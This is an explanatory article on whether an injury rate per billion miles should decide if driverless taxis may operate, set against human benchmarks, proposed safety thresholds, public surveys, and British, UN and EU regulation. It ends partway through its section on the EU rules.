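# Injuries per billion miles as a threshold for deploying driverless vehicles, and whether SAE Level 4 versus Level 5 matters

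## Driverless vehicles and the injury rate: the basic terms

A driverless vehicle drives itself in ordinary traffic with no human driver on board. Several companies now run fleets of them as taxis, mostly in American and Chinese cities. In many places a public authority must decide whether to allow such a service, and what number, if any, to base that decision on. One common answer is the injury rate, the number of injuries divided by the miles driven. By this standard, the authority would allow the service if its injury rate were lower than that of human drivers.

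With little numerical evidence, California has had to decide whether to allow driverless vehicles. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which asks for a statement that the vehicle has been tested and that the manufacturer considers it safe. To carry paying passengers, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise run commercial driverless taxis in parts of San Francisco. One commissioner admitted then that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). That October the Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permission after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

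Waymo alone has since driven enough miles to make the comparison possible. Making it properly takes some care over terms.

### One trip in Las Vegas

On 2 December 2026 Motional, a company majority-owned by Hyundai, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with nobody in the driver's seat. For example, a rider might request an UberX from a casino on the Strip to the Town Square shopping area. According to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), Uber may match this rider with a Motional Hyundai Ioniq 5 at no extra cost, and the rider can switch to a human driver instead.

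An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, with no human supervising it from the driver's seat. The driver-assistance features in many private cars don't qualify because, although they can steer and brake, a person has to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions a developer designed its system to drive in, such as area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. In Las Vegas, for example, Motional's pick-up points cover the Strip, the Downtown district and Town Square, and its cars do not yet go to the airport. The service area is the part of the ODD that passengers notice, but it is only a rough guide to the ODD, since a company may leave out a place because it lacks a permit or customers there.

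An operational design domain (ODD) can grow or shrink from one month to the next. Waymo took its cars off freeways in 2026 and returned them at the end of July, more than two months later. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in October the company began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week. Freeways and city streets have different injury rates, so a fleet's injury rate applies to the roads it drove on during the period measured and may not hold for roads the company adds later.

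*Driverless operation* means driving on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Motional's cars joined the Uber app in March 2026 with a person behind the wheel, so the miles they drove that way don't count as driverless. Waymo calls its own driverless miles "rider-only". Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) prefer "driverless operation" in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, because the car often has no rider either.

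Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from Waymo's filings with the California commission that 47.9% of the company's 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September were driven with no rider aboard. An empty car can injure only people outside it, which by itself lowers the number of people injured per mile.

A driverless trip can still involve human help. Over the same three months, Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times, or about 4.9 times per thousand miles. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives advice or route guidance while the car itself keeps driving. Miles with remote assistance still count as driverless.

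### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest American operator. It was serving 15 US cities at the end of October, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited the news site Semafor's figure of roughly 4,000 cars and reported more than half a million paid rides a week. Tesla has more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, according to a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cited in December in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Zoox, an Amazon company, runs pod-shaped taxis in Las Vegas and joined the Uber app there in November, a month before Motional's cars went driverless. In China, the main operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless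 rides a week at its peak in October 2025.

### Rates per mile

These fleets differ so much in size that injury counts are useless for comparing them with one another or with a country's whole driving population. Comparisons therefore use a rate, which is the number of events divided by the miles driven, scaled to a round number of miles to make it easy to read.

Studies of driverless fleets mostly give injury rates per million miles, American national statistics give them per 100 million, and British ones per billion. A rate of 1 injury per million miles equals 100 per 100 million miles, or 1,000 per billion.

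The most-quoted American baseline comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013. Crashes that year caused 2.3 million reported injuries, or 770 per billion miles, and 32,719 deaths, or 10.9 per billion miles.

The death rate on American roads rose after that and then fell somewhat. Brookings reports 42,795 deaths in 2022, or 1.35 per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, gave an early estimate of about 39,300 deaths for 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. The injury rate has hardly changed. NHTSA estimates that about 2.4 million people were injured in 2023, or about 750 per billion miles.

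Great Britain's rates are much lower, at about 5 deaths and 400 casualties per billion vehicle miles in 2023. The Department for Transport recorded about 1,600 deaths and 133,000 casualties of all severities, including the deaths, on some 330 billion vehicle miles that year.

| Event | Per million miles | Per 100 million miles | Per billion miles | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 | 0.0109 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 92 million |
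| US deaths, 2022 | 0.0135 | 1.35 | 13.5 | 74 million |
| British deaths, 2023 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 | 200 million |
| US reported injuries, 2013 | 0.77 | 77 | 770 | 1.3 million |
| British casualties, 2023 | 0.4 | 40 | 400 | 2.5 million |
| US reported crashes, 2013 | 1.9 | 190 | 1,900 | 530,000 |

The last column gives the inverse of the rate, which some writers prefer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired American drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. That is 5 deaths per billion miles, about the average for all drivers in Britain, including drunk ones.

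So "as safe as a human driver" is a different target in different countries. A taxi fleet that matched the American death rate would have reached *parity* in the United States, meaning a rate no higher than the human one, but on British roads it would be more than twice as deadly as the traffic around it. The human rate chosen for the comparison is the *human benchmark*, and it needs as much scrutiny as the fleet's own record. For example, national injury rates rest on police reports and miss unreported injuries, so Kalra and Paddock gave a second American figure of 1,030 per billion miles to allow for them.

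"Per billion miles" is a scale, and no fleet has driven a billion miles without a driver. Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles in October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Any injury rate per billion miles for its fleet is therefore a smaller count multiplied by three or more.

The mileage used to calculate an injury rate can be as doubtful as the injury count. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because only Waymo publishes the figures they needed. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Three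 months earlier the company had claimed 1 million unsupervised miles, as Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. If only half of the 10 million miles were driverless and two injuries occurred in that half, the correct rate would be 400 injuries per billion miles, but dividing by the full 10 million would give 200.

### What an "injury rate" counts

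Two people can look at the same roads over the same year and publish different injury rates without either making a mistake. "Injury rate" may refer to any of these:

- people injured
- crashes in which at least one person was injured
- vehicles involved in such crashes

Suppose human drivers in a town cover 10 million miles and have one injury crash, in which two cars collide and three people are hurt. That is a rate of 300 injured people, 100 injury crashes or 200 vehicles in injury crashes per billion miles.

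If a small driverless fleet operates in the same town and its cars are exactly as likely per mile to be in an injury crash as the human-driven cars, its rate should also be 200 vehicles per billion miles. Over 10 million miles, the fleet can expect two of its cars to be in injury crashes, each with a human-driven car. The company would then record two crashes in 10 million miles, or 200 crashes per billion miles. Comparing this with the town's 100 crashes per billion miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as human drivers, even though they are equally safe.

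A two-car crash between human drivers enters the town's statistics once, although both cars contributed miles. A fleet's crash rate also counts each crash once but leaves out the other car's miles. Counting injured people has the same problem, since the fleet's two crashes would hurt six people, or 600 per billion miles against the town's 300. Counting the vehicles involved in crashes for both the town and the fleet removes the problem. Teoh and colleagues therefore compare crash *involvements* per million miles, where a collision between two human drivers counts as two involvements.

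The national injury and death figures above are counts of people. Kalra and Paddock's 770 per billion miles and the British 400 also measure injuries to people, so neither can be compared with a driverless company's figure for crashes, or for vehicles in crashes, until one is converted into the other.

Crash rates also can't be compared directly if they include crashes of different severity. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That is 6,000 per billion, about three times the 1,900 reported crashes per billion miles that Kalra and Paddock give for American drivers. But the California commission counts any contact, however minor, while the American figure covers only reported crashes. When Teoh and colleagues kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, Waymo's rate was well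 below the human one.

Much of the appeal of an injury rate over a plain crash rate is that it excludes most minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers. But someone still has to judge whether a passenger who complained of a sore neck and then walked away was injured, and a company under a federal reporting order may decide differently from two drivers exchanging phone numbers at the roadside.

### Levels 4 and 5

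People often describe driverless cars by their level of autonomy rather than their safety record. The levels come from SAE International's J3016 standard. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures within a limited operational design domain. At Level 5, it does the same on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

Teoh and colleagues put the highest level deployed today at Level 4, which fits the Las Vegas trip because the car serves only some districts. Kalra and Paddock had Level 5 in mind. Because a Level 5 car can go anywhere, they used human injury and death rates for the whole United States as their benchmark, including motorcycles, heavy trucks and buses. They noted that the same statistical method would apply to other kinds of automation, but that the human benchmark would have to change. A taxi that stays in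 central Las Vegas should be compared with the human injury rate on similar streets rather than the national rate of 770 per billion miles.

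## How much safer than a human driver should a driverless car be?

An authority that knows the injury rates of a fleet and of human drivers must still decide how much lower, if at all, the fleet's rate has to be. It could allow the cars once they match the average driver, require them to match a good driver, or wait until they injure a tenth as many people per mile as the average driver. The American average is 770 reported injuries per billion miles, so the strictest of these standards would allow 77.

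### Three options put to the British public

In December 2020 Britain's law reform bodies asked the public how safe a self-driving vehicle should be. Respondents to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020) could choose between three standards:

- The vehicle is as safe as a careful and competent human driver.
- The vehicle causes no crash for which a human driver would be at fault.
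- Self-driving vehicles are, overall, safer than the average human driver.

British law already judges people's driving against that of a *careful and competent driver*. This standard describes conduct and does not specify an injury rate, though the commissions noted that such drivers have very few collisions, while drivers in general have many. They also saw a drawback to applying the standard strictly. A car might be much better than people at some things and slightly worse at others, and a regulator who waited for it to equal the best humans in every situation might deny the public the overall benefit for years.

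Under the fault standard, which comes from negligence law, a driverless car is to blame for a crash if a court would have held a human liable for driving the same way. Engineers like this standard because they can express much of it as formulas. Mobileye, an Intel company, has published such rules for keeping a safe distance around the car, and a developer can show that its software obeys them without driving billions of miles. But no set of rules covers everything that happens on a road, and a car can contribute to a crash without being legally to blame. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that automated cars usually stop when they can't interpret a situation, and that more than half of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision. The driver behind is often blamed for those.

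Only the comparison with the average driver directly uses injury rates. The commissions found it intuitive because it would seem wrong to keep a car off the road if it reduced casualties. They worried, though, that the news would identify the people driverless cars killed, while nobody could identify the people they saved. Car passengers might also get the safety gains while pedestrians face the added risks. The comparison would require good data on both human drivers and driverless cars.

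The commissions asked separately about a test from British workplace safety law, which requires an employer to reduce a risk until the next precaution would take an unreasonable amount of money, time and trouble. The test works best in industries with established good practice, and it doesn't show how many injuries the public would accept from a new kind of car.

The consultation as a whole drew 117 responses. No standard won a clear majority, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021). Respondents did agree that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). After the consultation, Parliament made the careful and competent driver the legal standard.

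Another possible threshold is a fixed multiple of the average human driver's safety, such as two, ten or even a hundred times.

### Who the average driver is

The national injury rate covers every mile driven, including those driven by people who were drunk, texting, half asleep or well over the speed limit. A driverless car doesn't drink or text, so if its injury rate equals the national one, it must be making other mistakes often enough to cancel that advantage. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) places the safety of such a car between that of a drunk driver and a sober one.

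He also estimated how much safer a "model" driver is, meaning one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. His data came from an American study that used cameras and sensors in cars to record more than 3,500 drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts examined 905 crashes and nearly 20,000 short samples of ordinary driving. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes.

To interpret that figure, Goodall needed the share of ordinary driving that was model driving, which he calculated from the results for distraction. Drivers were distracted in 68.3% of crashes and 51.93% of ordinary driving, so distracted driving produced 0.683 ÷ 0.5193 = 1.315 times its proportional share of crashes. Distracted drivers crashed twice as often as model drivers, so model driving must have produced half that, or 0.658 times its proportional share. Dividing 12.3% by 0.658 gives 18.7%, the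 share of ordinary driving that was model driving.

Model drivers therefore crash about a third less often than drivers in general, at 13.5 crashes per million miles against 20.2. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Attentive drivers had almost exactly the model rate, while sober drivers as a group had 20.1. Drivers with a child in the back seat had only 6.7, so people can do better than the model driver.

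Alcohol probably makes so little difference here because the count includes low-speed bumps that did no damage. It matters much more in fatal crashes. Koopman estimates one death per 200 million miles for unimpaired Americans. The figure for all drivers in 2022 was one per 74 million miles, so the estimate would put the unimpaired death rate 63% below the average.

Goodall assumes the one-third reduction also applies to injuries, though he measured it on crashes of every kind. If it does, a model driver injures about 515 people per billion miles, and a fleet that matches the American average injures 50% more.

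Whether matching the average human injury rate is a good reason to refuse a driverless fleet depends on whose driving the fleet replaces. If the cars took over a representative sample of all American driving, the number of injuries would stay the same. Injuries would rise if the cars mostly replaced sober taxi drivers, and fall if they mostly took home people who would otherwise have driven drunk. Similarly, a careful driver who leaves her own car at home and takes a driverless taxi of average safety raises her own risk.

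### The case for releasing the cars early

Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, so keeping slightly safer driverless cars off the road also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves estimated how many deaths in another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars to the public once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver.

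RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examined 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in most of them in the near term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported a gain of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

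RAND describes two of these futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of American miles 40 years after their release. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

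The initial 10% improvement in safety contributes very little to this result. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of road deaths times the share of miles the cars drive times the reduction in risk. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer would save about 185 people. Cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would save about 27,000. Early release saves more lives in the model because it brings forward the years in which the cars are both common and very safe.

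The argument therefore needs several premises:

1. The cars' miles replace human miles and don't add to them.
2. The cars improve faster when many of them are on public roads, and small-scale testing can't bring the same improvement as quickly.
3. No early crash turns the public against them.
4. A regulator can tell a car that is 10% safer than the average driver from one that isn't.
5. Only the total number of deaths matters, whoever the victims are.

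It is doubtful that driverless taxi miles replace human-driven miles one for one. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider aboard. If someone gives up her own car for such a service, each mile she travels takes about 1.9 miles of driving. If the empty miles are as risky as the others, the taxi has to be about 48% safer per mile before her switch prevents any injuries. The required safety advantage is smaller if she would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, which also runs empty between fares. The RAND model lets users enter a change in total travel, but they have to choose the figure.

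Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that their model doesn't predict how quickly driverless cars will spread or improve. The user supplies both, and the model calculates the deaths. The 500 scenarios therefore show what would follow from many different assumptions about learning, but not which assumptions are right. RAND expected faster learning after release because the software improves with experience of varied roads and weather, which small test fleets gather slowly. Kalra and Groves thought that waiting might do no harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they considered such improvement implausible.

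Waymo's record since then is evidence against them. Its published figures in mid-2026 showed 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an article in the transport writer Andrew Miller's newsletter, Changing Lanes. That distance is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo passed the 75% mark, at least for injury crashes, with a fleet of a few thousand taxis. But it did so by driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so its record supports a gradual release rather than keeping the cars on test tracks. A choice between selling cars to everyone in 2020 and selling none until 2040 leaves out that option.

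Kalra told RAND that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else. A 2023 crash in California partly tested that warning. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept running, so the damage was limited to one company.

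Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted method existed in 2017 for recognising a 10% improvement. Detecting a small difference in injury rates takes far more miles than detecting a large one. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar add that developers use different technologies and measure safety in different ways, so a regulator would have to establish the improvement separately for each company.

Goodall argues that it matters who dies as well as how many. He imagines a car that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians. Although it saves 900 lives on balance, he thinks it may still be unacceptable, because pedestrians are harmed while others benefit.

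A year earlier, in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra had suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives in the end if early deployment let developers improve them quickly. But she also noted that if the standard were set at the human average, companies might make their cars only as safe as the law required. When RAND published the 2017 work, it disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

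### Ten times safer: the Gain and Guard rule

In June 2026 an American campaign group proposed a much higher bar. People whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in crashes founded Families for Safe Streets in 2014. The group's proposal, the Gain and Guard rule, is the centrepiece of Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*. It has two conditions for full-scale commercial deployment:

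- *Gain*: the vehicles have at least ten times lower death, injury and crash rates than human drivers, on average across all the operational design domains in which they have permission to drive. The average is weighted by exposure, so a domain counts in proportion to the driving done there.
- *Guard*: none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single domain.

Suppose human drivers injure one person per million miles both by day and by night, and a fleet drives 95 million miles by day and 5 million by night. Humans would have injured 100 people. If the fleet injures four by day and six by night, its total of ten meets the Gain condition. But humans would have injured five people at night, so the fleet fails the Guard condition. Without the Guard condition, a company could hide dangerous night driving behind a very good daytime record. The condition is hard to apply, though,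 because a difference between six injuries and five could easily be chance.

Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, gave its reasons in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. Human drivers killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023, and he objects to measuring success against harm that a safety policy should eliminate. His model is commercial aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and independently investigate every serious failure. He thinks driverless cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that this minimum should rise over the years towards a hundred times.

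Conner says aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile and attributes the difference to governance. Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017 show a smaller gap, with car occupants dying about 280 times as often as airline passengers per mile travelled and about 15 times as often per hour. Part of the advantage per mile comes from speed, because an airliner covers several hundred miles in an hour. Aviation's methods may well explain much of the large difference that remains per hour.

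The thresholds discussed so far look like this when applied to the American average of 770 injuries per billion miles:

| Standard | Reduction from the average human rate | People injured per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | none | 770 |
| Early release in *The Enemy of Good* | 10% | 693 |
| Goodall's model driver | 33% | about 515 |
| Two times safer | 50% | 385 |
| Four times safer | 75% | 193 |
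| Ten times safer | 90% | 77 |
| A hundred times safer | 99% | 8 |

Ten times safer means a 90% reduction, the strictest policy Kalra and Groves modelled and the one they expected to cause many deaths by delaying deployment. Miller, who advised the group on the framework and has endorsed it, calls this the strongest objection. The group answers with a five-stage path from simulation to full commercial deployment. Cars only two or four times safer than human drivers could run in supervised pilots on public roads, and would reduce injuries while their developers improved them. Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) explains that regulators decide when a company moves up a stage, because the group rejects the car industry's practice of certifying its own products.

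How well this answers the objection depends on how large a pilot is allowed to grow. If a company with cars four times safer than human drivers could run only a few hundred of them, most of the injuries that wider use could have prevented would still happen. If it could run tens of thousands, the rule would do little harm, but the tenfold requirement would hardly restrict anyone.

Critics also fear that a tenfold requirement would protect Waymo, the market leader, by shutting out competitors that couldn't meet it. Miller replies that competitors could still enter the market through the pilot stages, and that a useful standard is one that some systems meet and others don't. He believes Waymo already meets this one, but the figures he cites only partly support him. A 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes is about 17 times safer, but an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes is only between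 five and six times safer. Because the Gain condition covers injuries of every severity, Waymo would still be in the pilot stage on those figures, and the rule wouldn't protect its market yet.

Also in June 2026, the British government proposed requiring driverless cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, but no safer, and asked the public whether it agreed. According to the Department for Transport, developers had argued that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard. The department also feared that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules then in preparation, slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. The Gain condition does define a higher standard in a way, because it sets a multiple of the average driver's rate. But nobody has established how many times safer than average a careful and competent driver is. The nearest estimate is Goodall's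 model driver, at about one and a half times, and by that measure the British standard is far easier to meet than the American group's.

### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many people would side with the campaigners, although the numbers are shaky. Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, in China, what death rate they would accept on the roads, with some answering about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. Half of each group would accept 2 deaths per billion miles from human drivers but only 0.28 from self-driving cars, about a seventh as many. The researchers concluded that the public would tolerate self-driving cars that were 75% to 80% safer than human drivers and would broadly accept them at 99%.

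Goodall, who reviewed the survey, noticed that its instructions gave American crash and death rates about a quarter as high as the real ones. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about 90% safer than the figure they had read, which is about 98% safer than the true American rate of 11.3 deaths per billion miles in 2018. The rate they would accept from human drivers was less than a fifth of the real American rate. People who reject the risk of ordinary driving in a survey but ride in cars every day may not apply their stated threshold in practice.

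Nees tried to avoid tiny numbers by asking about rank. He recruited 504 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had them mark, on a scale from the least safe driver to the safest, where they ranked and where a self-driving car should rank. About 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver. The typical respondent chose the 74th percentile for themselves and wanted the car almost nine points higher, and 66% wanted a car safer than themselves. Most people's belief that they are already safer than the average driver helps to explain why that standard persuades so few of them.

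Goodall doubts that a regulator could turn these answers into a rule. A driver at the 40th percentile for safety who thinks she is at the 70th and asks for a car at the 90th may want a car at the 90th, or only one 20 points better than she is, which would be at the 60th. Many drivers also never crash, so a rule requiring the 99th percentile might not allow a car any crashes.

Most people in these surveys had never ridden in a driverless car. Americans now take more than half a million paid Waymo rides a week, so many of them evidently accept whatever risk they think the cars carry, but the pedestrians and cyclists around those cars haven't made that choice.

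For Britain's Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held six workshops in three locations, where members of the public had time to learn about the subject and discuss the trade-offs before forming a view (*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles*, 2026). Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. Many found the phrase ambiguous. The workshops can show how people reason when they have time to think, but there were too few to show what share of the population holds a view.

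An earlier government consultation found 56% of respondents in favour of the same standard and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious one, while others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed standard or that it would reduce collisions. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't show what the general public thinks either.

The workshop participants mostly described good driving as a set of behaviours and seldom mentioned statistics or outcomes. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others welcomed the idea. A low injury rate would not be enough for people who think this way. A regulator would also have to show them how the car behaves at a crossing or behind a cyclist.

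## How regulators and developers use the comparison

Regulators mostly judge safety as those workshop participants did, by how a car drives, and also check how its maker manages risk. Few set an injury rate. European Union law gives a figure, but it is for deaths, and manufacturers may use another method. Britain and the United Nations compare a driverless car with a careful and competent human driver but don't quantify that driver's safety. The American federal government and California set neither a number nor a comparison with a human driver.

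| Authority | Comparison with human drivers | Figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No riskier than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | 1 death per 10 million hours, as an indication | In force since 2022 |
| Great Britain | As safe as careful and competent drivers | None | Act passed in 2024, detailed principles published as a draft in June 2026 |
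| United Nations | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | None | Approved in June 2026, binding regulation not yet in force |
| United States, federal | None | None | Companies must report crashes |
| California | None | None | Permits required |
| San Francisco | National human rates | 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles | A local agency's proposal, without legal force |

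### Britain chooses behaviour over a number

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driverless car first needs type approval, which covers its technical standards. The transport secretary then authorises the car if it can drive itself safely and legally. Once it is on the road, the government can monitor it, penalise the company and investigate crashes.

When deciding whether to authorise driverless cars, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026. Parliament had already set two aims for the statement: authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the cars than without them. Checking the second aim requires counting injuries or crashes, but the draft contains no numerical target.

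Two people had suggested a numerical safety threshold in an earlier call for evidence and in the public workshops, such as requiring the cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or to match the safest few per cent of them. The department gave several reasons for refusing to set one.

The department's main reason was a shortage of data. Suppose a pilot has 100 cars and each drives 40,000 miles a year. Together they cover 4 million miles, in which British drivers would injure or kill 1.6 people on average. The department would learn little about the pilot's true casualty rate from a first year with either no casualties or three.

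The department also doubted that it could build a fair human benchmark. Injury rates differ between types of road, local data are limited, and official statistics may miss some collisions. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes comparisons between places unreliable. An injury rate can also be measured only after a car has been in use, so the transport secretary wouldn't know the car's British rate when making the decision.

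A company could answer that last point with its record from another country. The department cited Waymo's American results as evidence that driverless cars can outperform the average driver, but warned that they came from one operator and might not carry over to Britain. The draft allows such evidence, but any human drivers used for comparison must be representative of similar places and circumstances, and of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. So an injury rate could still help a company's application, but it would have to be compared with a stricter benchmark than the national average.

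The draft has ten principles instead of a number, and most of them describe good driving. The car should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably and take care around vulnerable road users and emergency services. It should also stay within its design limits and suit the territory where it operates. Examiners can test most of this before launch, in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework for human driving examiners to assess driverless pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, in which the standard for a careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to enter examiner training.

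The department reasons that if each car shows careful and competent behaviour, the cars will together be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the roads will be safer. That inference is the weak point of the approach. When a person passes a driving test, the examiner can assume that she will cope with most situations the test left out, because drivers tend to share a general understanding of the world. Software might pass every test and then fail in a situation that a ten-year-old would understand. The department itself expects the cars to have different capabilities from people and to bring different risks.

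Monitoring should reveal any such failure. The transport secretary must publish a yearly assessment of the fleet, including how far it meets Parliament's two aims, but the government has not yet chosen the measures. Its objections to a numerical target will also apply to the early reports, because the fleets will still be small and the local benchmarks unreliable.

One principle is that the cars should reduce risk for everyone and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which goes beyond what an average injury rate can measure. This addresses Goodall's worry about a car that saves its occupants at the expense of pedestrians. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

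A driverless taxi service also needs local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent that include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and the emergency services. A low injury rate alone might therefore not be enough for a service to gain consent in London.

### The United Nations and the "competent and careful" driver

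Britain chose its standard partly to match international rules that were then nearly complete. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. A global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States and China, which can choose whether to write it into their own law. A UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union.

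The UN Regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the treaty gives member countries six months to object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July. They will have adopted it unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

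Both texts require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN Regulation describes this as a "general concept", and neither text gives a crash rate for such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the official guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they determined and applied the concept, taking national differences into account. A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or both, and the guidance would not presume that either approach is better.

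Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's own argument. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, emphasises that the drafters preferred a *safety case* to a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A company might claim that its taxi can safely pass a school at closing time. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that the sensors detect a child stepping out between parked cars, that the taxi slows down near the school, and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. Track tests, simulations and engineering analysis would support each claim. A low measured injury rate could also support the overall claim, but it would be weak evidence if the fleet had rarely driven past schools.

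An authority also has to trust the company that wrote the safety case, so the UN rules require an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the product, proof that simulations are credible, a data recorder in each vehicle, and monitoring and reporting after launch. These checks can expose a careless company, but they don't establish how much evidence is enough, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

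China led the drafting of the global regulation's core content, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Its industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4, with more detailed technical requirements. According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), drafting was complete by late June and the national standard was going through approval. It includes standardised test scenarios and safety baselines for each level of automation. Neither report mentions an injury rate.

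### The European Union's one death in 10 million hours

The European Union has the nearest thing to a numerical threshold in law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, defines *unreasonable risk* as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. The standard is therefore parity with manual driving in the same kind of service, so a driverless taxi is compared with manually driven taxis and a driverless bus with manually driven buses.

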